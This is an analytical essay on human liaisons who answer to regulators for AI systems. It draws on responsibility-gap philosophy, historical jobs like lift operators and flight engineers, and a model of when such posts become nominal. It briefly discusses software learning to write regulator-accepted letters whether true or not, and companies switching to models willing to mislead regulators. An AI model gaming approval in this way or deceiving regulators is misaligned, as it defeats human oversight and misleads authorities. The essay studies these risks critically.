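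Liaisons may also help to train their replacements. When a liaison corrects a machine's draft, she produces a bad sentence and a better one, often with a reason for the change. If the firms' lawyers allowed it, a software supplier could collect such corrections from hundreds of firms and use them to improve its product. GDPval is a small example of this. The experts who compared pieces of work for Patwardhan and colleagues also wrote down their reasons, and the researchers trained the automated grader to judge in the experts' style. The grader is faster and cheaper than the experts, though the researchers don't consider it a full substitute.

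A liaison's corrections are worse training data than they look. They show what she changed, but not the errors she overlooked or the phone call in which she learned that a sentence was wrong. It is also rarely clear whether the final letter was true, since a regulator may accept a false one. Software trained on accepted letters would learn to write letters that regulators accept, true or not, as Schmidt tried to do. To train it to write true ones, a company would have to check its old answers against the raw records, and few companies will want to find out which were right.

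Automation can make liaisons less useful even without any data from them. People learn the job partly by doing the dull parts, such as reading logs and writing first drafts. Someone who has only ever corrected a machine's drafts may not recognise a suspicious log entry. Mills's glossary defines "cognitive erosion" as the decline in people's knowledge and judgement when they rely on AI for a long time. If this happens to liaisons, they will catch fewer errors each year, and the second premise could come true because they have got worse, even if the machines have stopped improving. A firm could prevent this by having its liaisons investigate a few requests a year from scratch and comparing their answers with the software's. This would take perhaps 30 hours each time and would also show whether the liaisons still find anything that the software misses.

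## Whether the answer must come from a person

Suppose software could do all of a liaison's work, from finding the records and detecting when two engineers contradict each other to writing a letter at least as accurate as hers. A regulator may still want a person to take responsibility for the letter. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's study of AI, said in July 2026 that "you need a human on the hook".

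There are several reasons someone might think the answer must come from a person. A person has something to lose if the letter is false. A person might refuse to send it. The people affected may deserve an explanation from another human being. The law may also keep requiring a person long after the original reasons have gone. These arguments support different jobs, and some of them don't support the liaison's.

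### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 philosophy paper, *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, it is fairly easy to tell who had control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

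Responsibility is harder to assign when machines keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. If nobody else had enough control over the lift either, nobody is responsible. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

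Matthias rejects what he calls the "trivial solution", in which a company has a human expert check every decision and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. If every machine came with an expert, he says, nobody would need the machine. This is a good objection to relying on operators but a weaker one to relying on liaisons, because one liaison can answer for thousands of decisions. But she can do so only because she arrives after the decisions are made, when she can no longer control them.

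Later writers have divided the gap into several. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes five from a European Commission report on driverless vehicles.

| Gap | What is missing | Can a liaison fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to give a public account of the harm | Yes, if she can find out what happened |
| Culpability | Someone to blame for the harm | Only for her own answers |
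| Compensation | Someone to pay damages | No, but the company or its insurer can |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent or reduce harm | Only if she has authority over the system |
| Virtue | People disposed to take responsibility for what machines do | Perhaps, but no contract can guarantee it |

A liaison is best suited to filling the accountability gap, by explaining what the system did and why. A company that also expects her to fill the culpability gap, by taking the blame for harm the system causes, is using her as a moral crumple zone.

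### What a person can lose

Someone who lies to a regulator can lose a job, a professional licence or, like Oliver Schmidt, several years of freedom, none of which software has to lose. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers how an army might punish an autonomous weapon that had bombed surrendering soldiers. He argues that destroying the robot, or docking its wages if it had any, would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that people could feel sorry about. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition.

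Regulators want accurate answers, and they may not need to be able to punish software to get them, since software that reports the logs correctly will do so without any threat. The threat of punishment matters for the people who choose and configure the software, because the lender's managers, for example, could set it to count only the late calls that debtors answered.

The regulator could fine the lender instead of threatening any one person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold accountable either the AI agent itself or something associated with it, such as its owner. Insurance can compensate the people who were harmed, and Matthias points out that societies already use insurance and taxes to share the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault. A company can also suffer large losses without being fined. According to *The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026),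 an opinion article by a former chief information security officer, Danske Bank lost nearly half its market value during its 2018 money-laundering scandal, before regulators had reached their conclusions.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply that fining a company works only because it hurts people, for example by reducing the shareholders' profits. Those people may have had nothing to do with the letter. Suppose hiding the retries would save the lender £1 million and the regulator has a one in ten chance of finding out. Hiding them is profitable on average unless the fine is more than £10 million. The liaison would keep almost none of the saving and could lose her career, so even a small risk may be enough to keep her honest. This seems the best reason to threaten a person as well as the company. The threat stops working if her managers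 share the gain with her through a bonus or a promotion.

Punishing people who lack control is a bigger problem. Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish a commander for targets that an autonomous weapon chose. Punishment also wouldn't work as a deterrent if the commander could do nothing about those targets. Likewise, threatening to fine the lender's liaison for the midnight calls wouldn't have prevented any of them.

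She does control her own letter, so the FCA's conduct rules seem about right here. But if software writes the letter from records she can't check, she no longer controls that either, and she can respond to the threat only by refusing to sign.

Champagne and Tonkens think it is valuable that a person can refuse responsibility. They propose that a president or general accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for everything an army's autonomous weapons do, much as a ship's captain already accepts blame for officers' actions she had no part in. They think this is fair if the leader consents freely and knows the risks, because she accepts the responsibility in exchange for a prestigious office. She would have good reason to make sure the weapons worked properly, and she could decline to deploy them if she had doubts. In their view, an army should not use the weapons if nobody will accept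 the responsibility.

Accepting that responsibility might work for a president, who decides whether to deploy the weapons. A liaison who accepted it with no say over the agent would be closer to a sin eater, taking on the blame for what others did. Her consent would also mean less if she needed the salary. There is a good case for holding a person responsible, but it applies mostly to the executive who decides to use the agent. It supports punishing the liaison only for answers she was able to check.

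### What a person can refuse

Employees can also help a regulator by disobeying their employer, as the Volkswagen engineer did by telling CARB the truth. A liaison could refuse to send a misleading letter, resign, or report the company.

The obvious objection is that few people refuse. About 40 of that engineer's colleagues deleted documents. Shabad describes a Danske Bank whistleblower who testified before the Danish and European parliaments, but two months after the bank had published its own investigation and the chief executive had resigned. Nobody seems to have measured how often liaisons refuse, and any survey would probably miss people who left quietly.

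Even rare refusals can matter when a lie requires many people. Suppose the lender needs ten employees to help hide the retries, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If software replaces nine of them, the chance falls to 5 percent. This calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which colleagues often don't, and that managers don't pick the most obedient ones. But it suggests that a company that automates everyone except its liaison loses most of this protection, even if she is as likely to refuse or report the lie as each employee it replaced.

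A developer could also train a model to reject instructions to mislead a regulator, or build a system that sends the raw logs automatically. This might be more reliable than an employee who fears losing their job. But unless the law or the supplier prevents it, the company can change the instructions or switch to a model that will follow them, and nobody outside may notice. If the company dismisses a liaison for refusing, the former employee knows why and could tell the regulator.

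Regulators might do better to rely on an outside auditor, who doesn't need a promotion from the managers she is checking. She still depends somewhat on the company if it chooses and pays her, since it may not hire her again. She also spends only a few weeks there and sees mainly what she knows to ask for. If nobody had told her about the lender's second collections agent, she might have written a careful report on the first and missed the second, which an employee could have heard about over lunch.

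An outside auditor is probably the better choice for routine tests of controls, but she depends on employees to tell her facts that nobody wrote down. They may find it easier to answer her questions truthfully than to start a scandal by going to the regulator. The possibility of refusal is therefore a reason to keep and protect people who know how the system works. Engineers will often be more useful for this than a liaison, who may know only what the engineers have told her.

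### From one person to another

People may want more than accurate information. Sparrow argues that the families of people killed in war are entitled to know why they died, who was responsible, and what that person's reasons were. He says that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". A debtor who gets a call at midnight has lost much less than these families. But someone who loses her home because of an automated decision might also object to having another machine explain it.

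In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener gives a more detailed account of what people owe each other after an accident. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the parents can demand an answer from him, even though he doesn't deserve blame. He calls this "strict moral answerability", and a person has it if they caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

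To answer, the driver has to acknowledge his part, say what precautions he took and show that he takes the child's death seriously. Sometimes an apology is enough. He doesn't need to know much about brakes or road surfaces. Kiener contrasts the driver with an eyewitness, who can report what happened but doesn't have to justify it. Software could produce an excellent eyewitness report. It could also print an apology, but the parents would have little reason to care about it.

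Kiener thinks there is no responsibility gap when a driverless lorry hits somebody. Many people may meet his conditions for responsibility, and the difficulty is dealing with so many. He describes an accident in which software engineers, testers, regulatory compliance officers, the designers of the vehicle's displays and its users all played a role.

By this standard, a liaison who joined the lender in June owes debtors no personal answer for calls made in March, because she didn't cause the calls and had no duty to prevent them. The engineer who added the retries and the compliance staff who designed the test would have to answer. But these people are hard for debtors to find, and each may assume that another has already written to the debtors. The liaison's role would mainly be to work out who owes an answer and make sure they give it, though she can also apologise on the company's behalf.

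Some philosophers doubt that people are always owed an answer. According to Danaher, Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) argues that if no human can fairly take the blame and a machine is not the kind of thing that can, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be held responsible. Danaher himself thinks people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option fails somebody, as when a doctor must decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator. He argues that leaving some such choices to machines could relieve people of a burden. But a hospital that spared its doctors the choice in this way could still answer the family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator if they asked who had decided to use the machine and what rules it followed.

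People's attitudes may also change as they get used to AI. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that laypeople already spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems. People who grew up with software explaining their bills and test results may see no point in hearing from a compliance officer what software could tell them.

For ordinary questions, this seems likely. After a serious failure, familiarity may help less, because it comes mostly from occasions when the machine worked. People who are used to cash machines may still want to talk to a person when their savings disappear. Officials may change more slowly than the public, since they may have to justify to a minister why they accepted a machine's explanation. Shabad thinks regulators mainly want to know whether they can trust an organisation's account, and judge this partly by whether people with real understanding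 are in the room. He cites the Danish financial regulator's finding that Danske Bank's directors and executives couldn't answer some of its questions and referred instead to further internal investigations.

This argument is strongest after a death or a public scandal. People will then probably want to hear from the chief executive or the engineer, and the liaison will have prepared them. If software can prepare them instead, people could still want answers from a person without creating much work for liaisons.

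### Duties that outlive their reasons

The job could also last because nobody changes the law. Until lawmakers amend it, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, however good the software becomes. The UK's Senior Managers Regime will also stay as it is, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). Few politicians would want to abolish human oversight and risk being blamed if an accident followed.

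Lawmakers can move quickly, however, when companies complain about costs. The EU postponed its high-risk rules and weakened its AI literacy duty about two years after the AI Act came into force. Inertia also only helps predict whether a post will survive, not whether it does any good. Most of the legal duties that only a human can perform belong to overseers and senior managers, so a liaison benefits from them only if the company combines the liaison's job with one of those roles.

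A law can require a person to be present without ensuring that her presence makes a difference. In 2007, Sparrow expected that armies would promise to have a human approve every attack, but that the promise wouldn't last. The reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons to let them choose their own targets. In some kinds of combat there will be too little time for a human decision, and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its overseer. Sparrow also recognized that a person can make the final decision and still depend on the machine. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if an icon is wrong, his decision will probably be wrong too.

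A liaison has fifteen working days to answer, so speed is a weaker reason to reduce her role than it is in air defense, at least until regulators start automating their questions. Saving money is a stronger reason. A company that must keep a person can still spend less by giving her less time, fewer records and a draft she only has to sign.

Even so, a legal duty gives inspectors something to enforce. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, so inspectors can demand evidence of all three. After a scandal, a regulator may find it easier to strengthen a neglected post than to persuade lawmakers to create one. Both advantages depend on somebody checking what the person in the post actually does.

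### When the person stays and the work goes

One scenario on an online forum, narrated from 2041, describes how jobs held by people could become nominal without anyone abolishing them. Employees begin by consulting AI more often, and managers then reorganise the work around it. Experts watch the automated processes for a while to catch mistakes, but software soon takes over much of that too. By 2041, AI essentially runs most new companies. Some countries still require company officers to be human, and all but two small countries require human directors, but the people in these roles increasingly let AI do much or all of their work.

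In this imagined history, scandals in 2036 lead the United States and the EU to make the suppliers of management software liable when it helps a company break the law. Large suppliers become careful, but small ones sell software that more readily helps clients break the law, and go bankrupt when a client is caught. Their owners consider that risk worth taking. The attempted fix hardly involves the human officers. The scenario is explicitly not a prediction, but it shows why liability for companies may not be enough, and why lawmakers might stop expecting much from human officers.

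An informal taxonomy of jobs on the same forum is more optimistic about people keeping their jobs. It assumes that AI can outperform humans at all mental and physical work, and lists the jobs that would still resist automation. One group is oversight and decision-making roles, such as judges, executives, financial regulators and safety supervisors. The taxonomy predicts that distrust of AI will protect these roles at first and then fade, but that society will decide, through law or social pressure, that humans should hold many of them permanently.

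The taxonomy doesn't mention liaisons. A liaison with authority to stop a system resembles a safety supervisor. One who only explains the system is closer to the taxonomy's group of people who attend meetings and pass information between humans and AI systems. The taxonomy guesses that each system would need 40 to 80 percent fewer people in that group, although there might be many more systems as they get cheaper. It adds that these jobs may erode as customers get used to dealing with AI directly. These are only guesses, but they suggest that a liaison who wants her job to last should ask for authority to stop the system.

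The two texts are compatible. In 2041, society could insist on human safety supervisors who then approve whatever the software recommends. Oversight would look healthy to anyone who only counted the supervisors' jobs.

### Telling a real post from a nominal one

Shabad proposes asking whether senior leaders could explain and defend an important decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without preparation or documents. He thinks accountability is "ceremonial" when the people who hold it can only describe what a system did.

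The test would need some changes for a liaison. She may not have worked there three years ago, and she should consult the records, since a confident memory can be wrong. A fairer test would give her the records without any AI summary and ask her to explain an old answer. Her past actions may be even more informative.

| Question | Evidence | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Has she ever changed an answer? | The software's draft beside the letter the company sent | Edits that affect only the style |
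| Has she ever delayed a release? | The planned date, her objection and the actual date | A delay the engineers wanted anyway |
| Has she ever contradicted the system? | Her written finding, and a later check of who was right | Rejecting correct results to look independent |
| Does her absence make a difference? | Letters the company sent during her holidays | A good deputy |
| Can she explain an old answer? | Her explanation from the original records | A rehearsed story |

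Whether a liaison has ever changed a drafted answer is the easiest question to check, because the company can store every draft. But a liaison who has never changed anything may have had good software. Suppose she would catch every serious error, one draft in 50 contains one, and she reviews 50 drafts a year. The chance that she sees no errors in a year is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, so a year without corrections is weak evidence that she is missing errors. Over three years the chance falls to about 5 percent, and an inspector should start to wonder whether she is missing them. If the software makes one serious error in 1,000 drafts, even three years without a correction would be normal, and the company would have to plant errors to find out whether she still notices them.

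Delayed releases are harder to interpret, because many liaisons have no power over releases. Their posts can still be more than a formality if they change what the regulator learns. But if a company tells the public that its liaison can stop a system, and she has never delayed anything, an inspector could ask whether she ever wanted to. She may never have had a reason, or she may have tried once and the managers overruled her.

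An inspector should also find out what happened to the liaison afterwards. If the lender postponed an update in March because of her, then in April gave the power to approve updates to someone more agreeable, her record would show that she once had real authority but not whether she still has it.

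## How long comparable jobs lasted and what that suggests

The job of liaison for an AI system is too new for anyone to know how long it will last. But people have tended machines, or answered for them, for more than 150 years, and some of those jobs have ended.

### The man who walked in front

From 1865, British law required at least three people to work a steam engine or other self-propelled vehicle on the road. One had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn people on horseback and signal to the driver, according to the text of the law in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*. The encyclopedia entry *Locomotive Acts* gives the speed limit as 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, which was slow enough for him to keep up.

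In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag in England and let the man walk only 20 yards ahead, where he was to help with horses if necessary. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles under three tons that gave off no visible smoke and pulled no more than one other vehicle, ending the requirement for light vehicles after 31 years. Heavier engines stayed under the older Acts, and in 1916 the trade magazine Commercial Motor was still explaining to readers which sections applied.

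The job of walking ahead of cars ended in 1896 because it held them to walking pace, which made them hardly worth buying. There were still plenty of horses to frighten, and no machine ever took over the walker's work. Companies have a similar reason to get rid of anyone who must approve each step an AI agent takes. That reason doesn't apply to a liaison who writes letters afterwards, because the letters don't slow the agent down.

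### Lift operators

Early lift operators controlled the speed by hand, stopped the lift level with the floor, and opened and closed the doors. Lift engineer Stephen Nichols, cited in The Health Care Blog, dates buttons to 1892, electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and the first lift without an operator to 1950. According to an NPR report cited in Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, the automated lift dates to 1900, and Americans took another five decades to get comfortable with it.

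"Automated lift" may mean different things in the two accounts. If Nichols is right, passengers' distrust explains less of the delay, because the lifts of 1900 couldn't yet do everything an operator did. But some passengers did distrust automated lifts. In 1963, some young women in New York refused to board an empty lift until several other people had got in, according to Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963).

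New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 in November 1963, according to Thomas Shortman, the president of their union. He expected the job to be gone from the city within a decade. The number had been falling by about 9 percent a year. At that rate around 4,000 operators would still have been working in 1973, so the decline would have had to speed up for his prediction to come true.

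Part of a lift operator's value by then was reassuring passengers, just as part of a liaison's value is reassuring regulators. Passengers got over their fear after enough safe rides. A regulator may take longer to trust automatic answers, because a false answer can look exactly like a true one, whereas a passenger notices at once if the lift stops between floors.

### The third seat in the cockpit

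The American flight engineer started out as a mechanic. In 1933 Pan American Airways began carrying one on flights in Latin America, where airfields had few repair facilities. According to a history in FAA's *World* (1981), the regulator's staff magazine, he fixed the plane and, because he had a federal licence, also certified it as fit to fly. On later planes flight engineers mostly watched instruments and operated controls that would otherwise have kept the pilots busy.

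After several fatal crashes in 1947, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. The lack of a flight engineer had not caused any of the crashes. Most involved the DC-4, which weighed 73,000 pounds, too little for the rule to apply.

American Airlines asked the Board to exempt the DC-6 from the flight engineer requirement, saying there was "nothing whatever for a flight engineer to do" on it. The cockpit had no place for one, so he would have to sit on a folding seat, out of reach of the controls. The Board refused, saying he could serve as an extra pair of eyes. If American was right, the law had created a job that had no real duties from the start.

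Unions could do the same. When jets arrived in the late 1950s, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) demanded that every cockpit crew member be a pilot. American Airlines had already promised the third seat to its mechanics, so it added a fourth man to avoid a strike. He had no real duties, drew full pay, and was soon known as the "featherbird". The airlines got rid of such posts only after nearly six years of disputes and a presidential commission.

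In 1965 the FAA began using crew workload instead of aircraft weight to decide whether new types of aircraft needed a flight engineer. Automation and better cockpit design had allowed two pilots to fly some jets alone. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for a crew of two in 1967, but United Airlines had to fly it with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. An FAA inspector could claim the third crew member's seat without notice, so the airline couldn't give that crew member any essential duties.

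The argument ended in 1981, when a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that adding a third crew member to the new jets "would not be justified in the interest of safety" (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, 1981). In 1980, two-person crews flew about 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures in the United States, and the country's certified airlines had no fatal accidents. The task force also noticed that pilots who usually flew in crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to crews of two mostly didn't. Regulators who have always dealt with a human liaison may have a similar bias, and it may fade in the same way.

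United's pilots gave up the third seat on the 737 that August. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says the union changed its position only after rigorous tests showed that two pilots were safe. Money probably mattered too. The government had stopped protecting airlines from competition, and by one estimate a third crew member cost up to $200,000 a year per jet. ALPA also says Boeing required three people on the first 737s, which contradicts the task force's chronology.

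Two-person crews spread quickly. Ten airlines flew 39 jets with crews of two in 1965, and 227 airlines flew 2,457 of them by the end of 1983, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989). But planes designed for a crew of three still needed a flight engineer. The Dallas Morning News' *As 727s retire, so do their flight engineers* (2002) describes Rich Royals, a 70-year-old engineer at American Airlines who expected to retire with the airline's last 727s that April. Reed (2006), in *DC-10's life as passenger jet almost over*, gives 8 January 2007 as the date of the DC-10's final domestic flight with Northwest, the last U.S. airline to use it for scheduled passenger service. The job continued even after that, since AviationPros' *Northwest to Retire Its Last DC10 Airplanes* mentions that the airline's older 747s also needed flight engineers.

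As of February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight engineer* (1965) still applied the old weight rule to heavy aircraft types that the government certified before 1964. *Flight Engineers* (1965), also in the Code, still lets people qualify as flight engineers. The job therefore ended plane by plane, and the job of answering for AI systems may end in a similar way. A company's newest agents may keep complete records of what they do while an older one still needs somebody who remembers how it works.

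The copilot's job still exists despite autopilots. Federal rules have required copilots on larger airliners since October 1931, although an airline executive called the idea "an economic absurdity" when the government first proposed it. The Air Line Pilots Association still campaigns to keep two pilots in every cockpit.

### Safety drivers

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009 with a person at the wheel to take over if needed. The project became Waymo, which opened a service to the public in Phoenix without safety drivers in 2020. By February 2026 its cars were driving themselves from start to finish, though Mint notes that a remote assistant may still have to calm passengers if a car breaks down and locks them inside.

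Developers generally still use safety drivers to test new vehicles, so the job has no single end date. It disappears from each service as the company comes to trust the software, much as flight engineers disappeared from each type of plane.

When safety drivers leave, somebody else has to answer the questions they would have faced. After Uber's crash in Arizona, prosecutors could charge the driver, but after Cruise's crash in San Francisco, officials could question only the company. Automating the job of watching over a machine can therefore create work for the people who answer for it.

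### Posts that answer to the authorities

European law has required medicine makers to have a "Qualified Person" since a 1975 directive. The company can't sell a batch until this person has certified that it was made and tested correctly, which gives Qualified Persons more power than most liaisons. The job requires a relevant degree and practical experience, and the authorities can suspend someone who neglects it.

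British firms at risk of handling criminals' money have had to name a money-laundering reporting officer since 1994. Staff tell the officer about suspicious customers, and the officer decides whether to report them to the authorities. An officer who should have reported a case and didn't can go to prison for up to five years. An EU regulation will add to such duties from July 2027 by requiring banks and many other businesses to have a compliance officer who reports suspicious transactions.

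Germany began to require many companies to have a data protection officer under a 1977 law, and the GDPR spread the post across the EU in 2018. In Britain, a 2022 government bill would have replaced the officer with a "senior responsible individual" from the company's own management. The government mainly wanted to reduce the burden on businesses, and its reasons had nothing to do with whether software could do the job. A later version of the bill kept the plan but lapsed in 2024, when Parliament dissolved for an election.

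### Whether answering really lasts longer than attending

| Job | Began | Latest position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker ahead of road vehicles (Britain) | 1865 | Gone for light vehicles since 1896 | Parliament exempted them |
| Lift operator (United States) | Before 1892 | Almost gone | Automatic lifts, once passengers accepted them |
| Flight engineer (United States) | 1933 | Almost gone from passenger flights since about 2007 | Automation and cost |
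| Copilot (United States) | Required since 1931 | Still required | Law, with union support |
| Robotaxi safety driver | 2009 | Gone from Waymo's public service, but still used in testing | Better software |
| Qualified Person (EU) | 1975 | Still required | Law |
| Money-laundering reporting officer (UK) | 1994 | Still required | Law |
| Data protection officer | 1977 in Germany, 2018 across the EU | Still required | Law |

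In these examples, people who tended machines have lost their jobs or are losing them, except for copilots, while people who answer to authorities have kept theirs. Much of this pattern comes from the choice of examples, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that liaisons' jobs will last.

Walkers, lift operators and flight engineers are well known because they disappeared, but few jobs disappear because of automation. The economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated just one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, the lift operator, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). Fox News adds that another 32 disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete. So most people who attended machines in 1950 had occupations that still exist, though many may have shrunk a great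 deal. Bessen's count is weak evidence about liaisons either way, because a census would probably include them among lawyers or compliance officers and wouldn't show it if they all lost their jobs.

The surviving posts are a similarly biased selection, because officers whom the law requires today are much easier to think of than those it used to require. One that it used to require more widely is the company secretary, who keeps a company's official records and makes sure its filings reach the public register. British law required every company to have one until 2008, when it dropped the requirement for private companies. Many kept theirs anyway. The law can therefore stop requiring a post without any new technology prompting the change, and the post can still survive.

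The bigger problem is that machines could do the lift operator's whole job by 1950, but until recently no software could do most of what a data protection officer or a Qualified Person does. Their jobs have lasted for decades without a threat from automation, but so had the lift operator's by 1930. The reporting officer's job is a slightly better test, since banks have long used software to pick out suspicious transactions and still have an officer decide which ones to report. But the software did only the first part of the work, and it produced so many false alarms that someone had to sort through them.

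Pan American's first flight engineers are better evidence, because they both looked after the plane and answered for it. Once planes became too complicated to repair in the air and airfields had their own mechanics, nobody needed a mechanic on board. Someone still had to certify a repaired plane as fit to fly, but that duty passed to mechanics on the ground. This is only partly reassuring for liaisons. The duty to answer for AI systems may last, but a company could likewise give it to its head of compliance and dismiss the liaison.

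### A model with three dates

In most of these cases the date when a machine could do the work was not the date when the job ended. A simple model for liaisons needs three dates:

- *M* is the year when machines can do the work.
- *L* is the year when the law stops requiring a person.
- *R* is the year when auditors and regulators stop asking for one.

Suppose any one of these needs is enough for the company to keep the post. The company then keeps its liaison until the latest of the three dates, max(*M*, *L*, *R*). If *M* comes before *L* or *R*, the post is nominal after *M*, because the liaison no longer affects the answers.

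If *M* is 2029, *R* is 2033 and *L* is 2036, all invented dates, the post becomes nominal in 2029 and disappears in 2036. From 2033 the law is the only reason to keep it. If no law ever required the post, it disappears in 2033, after four nominal years instead of seven. If regulators have never asked for a person either, the company can abolish the post in 2029, and it is never nominal.

| Machines can do the work | Law stops requiring a person | Auditors and regulators stop asking | Nominal | Gone |
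|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2036 | 2033 | 2029 to 2036 | 2036 |
| 2029 | No law requires one | 2033 | 2029 to 2033 | 2033 |
| 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 2029 to 2033 | 2033 |
| 2034 | 2036 | 2033 | 2034 to 2036 | 2036 |
| 2040 | 2036 | 2033 | Never | 2040 |

Delaying *M* from 2029 to 2034 shortens the nominal period from seven years to two but doesn't change when the job ends. Progress in AI may therefore help a liaison predict when her work will stop mattering, but not when her salary will stop. If lawmakers repeal the requirement in 2031, the job ends earlier, but not until 2033, because regulators still want a person until then.

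The model fits the third pilot's job on United's 737s fairly well if the pilots' union takes the place of the regulators. From the start, two pilots could fly the plane, and federal rules didn't require a third. But the union insisted on one until 1981, so the job existed in name only for about 13 years.

The model fits the walker badly. No machine could ever do his work, so the model predicts that his job would still exist. It ended because the work protected other people's horses and the owner of the vehicle didn't want to pay for it. The model assumes that a company wants the work done for its own sake until a machine can do it. If a company cares about truthful answers only because it has to, it will drop its liaison when the law and regulators no longer require them, even if no machine can replace her. In the last row of the table, the job would then end in 2036 instead of 2040.

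The dates also influence one another. If software answers accurately for several years, regulators may stop asking for a person sooner, and companies will have a better case for changing the law. A scandal could push both dates back. Machines will probably take over some parts of the work well before others, so *M* isn't really a single year.

### What forecasts of AI can add

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closest to giving a date for part of *M*. It estimates when AI companies will have an "automated coder", roughly an AI system that can do all of an AI company's programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks an automated coder is as likely as not to have arrived.

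An automated coder could read an agent's code for a liaison, but much of her other work is getting facts from colleagues and suppliers. A forecast of when programming will be automated may therefore give too early a date for her job as a whole.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about something much broader, artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Both dates assume that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that it exists was 80 percent.

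Those occupations include compliance officers and lawyers, so AI that met the definition could do nearly everything a liaison does. *M* should then come no later than general AI, and probably earlier, since a company only needs software that is good at this one job. With the invented legal and regulatory dates, the post would be nominal for eight years if *M* were 2028 and would never become nominal if *M* were 2050. Neither group was forecasting this job, and their forecasts don't help estimate *L* or *R*.

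Demand for liaisons may well rise in the meantime. Several legal duties, such as the EU's rules for high-risk systems and Illinois's annual audits, begin only in late 2027 or 2028. If software could do the work by 2029, companies would be hiring people for these new duties a year or two before it could take over. Rising employment wouldn't show that the job was safe. New York, for example, had 35,000 lift operators in 1950, the year Nichols gives for the first lift without an operator.

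Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how long the liaison's job will last. Shortman had 13 years of falling numbers when he predicted the end of the lift operator, but nobody has yet counted the liaisons. On human oversight more generally, Anthony Moisant, the chief information officer of the job site Indeed, says in IT Brew's *AI observability needs humans in the loop in order to excel* that he thinks AI is "many many moons away" from writing, reviewing and releasing software without humans, and that he doesn't believe accountability will ever shift to AI. Tiffany (2026), in *Beyond the quick-win*, argues that companies should design human judgment into their AI systems and not treat it as temporary oversight. Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, asks how long people will stay in the loop.
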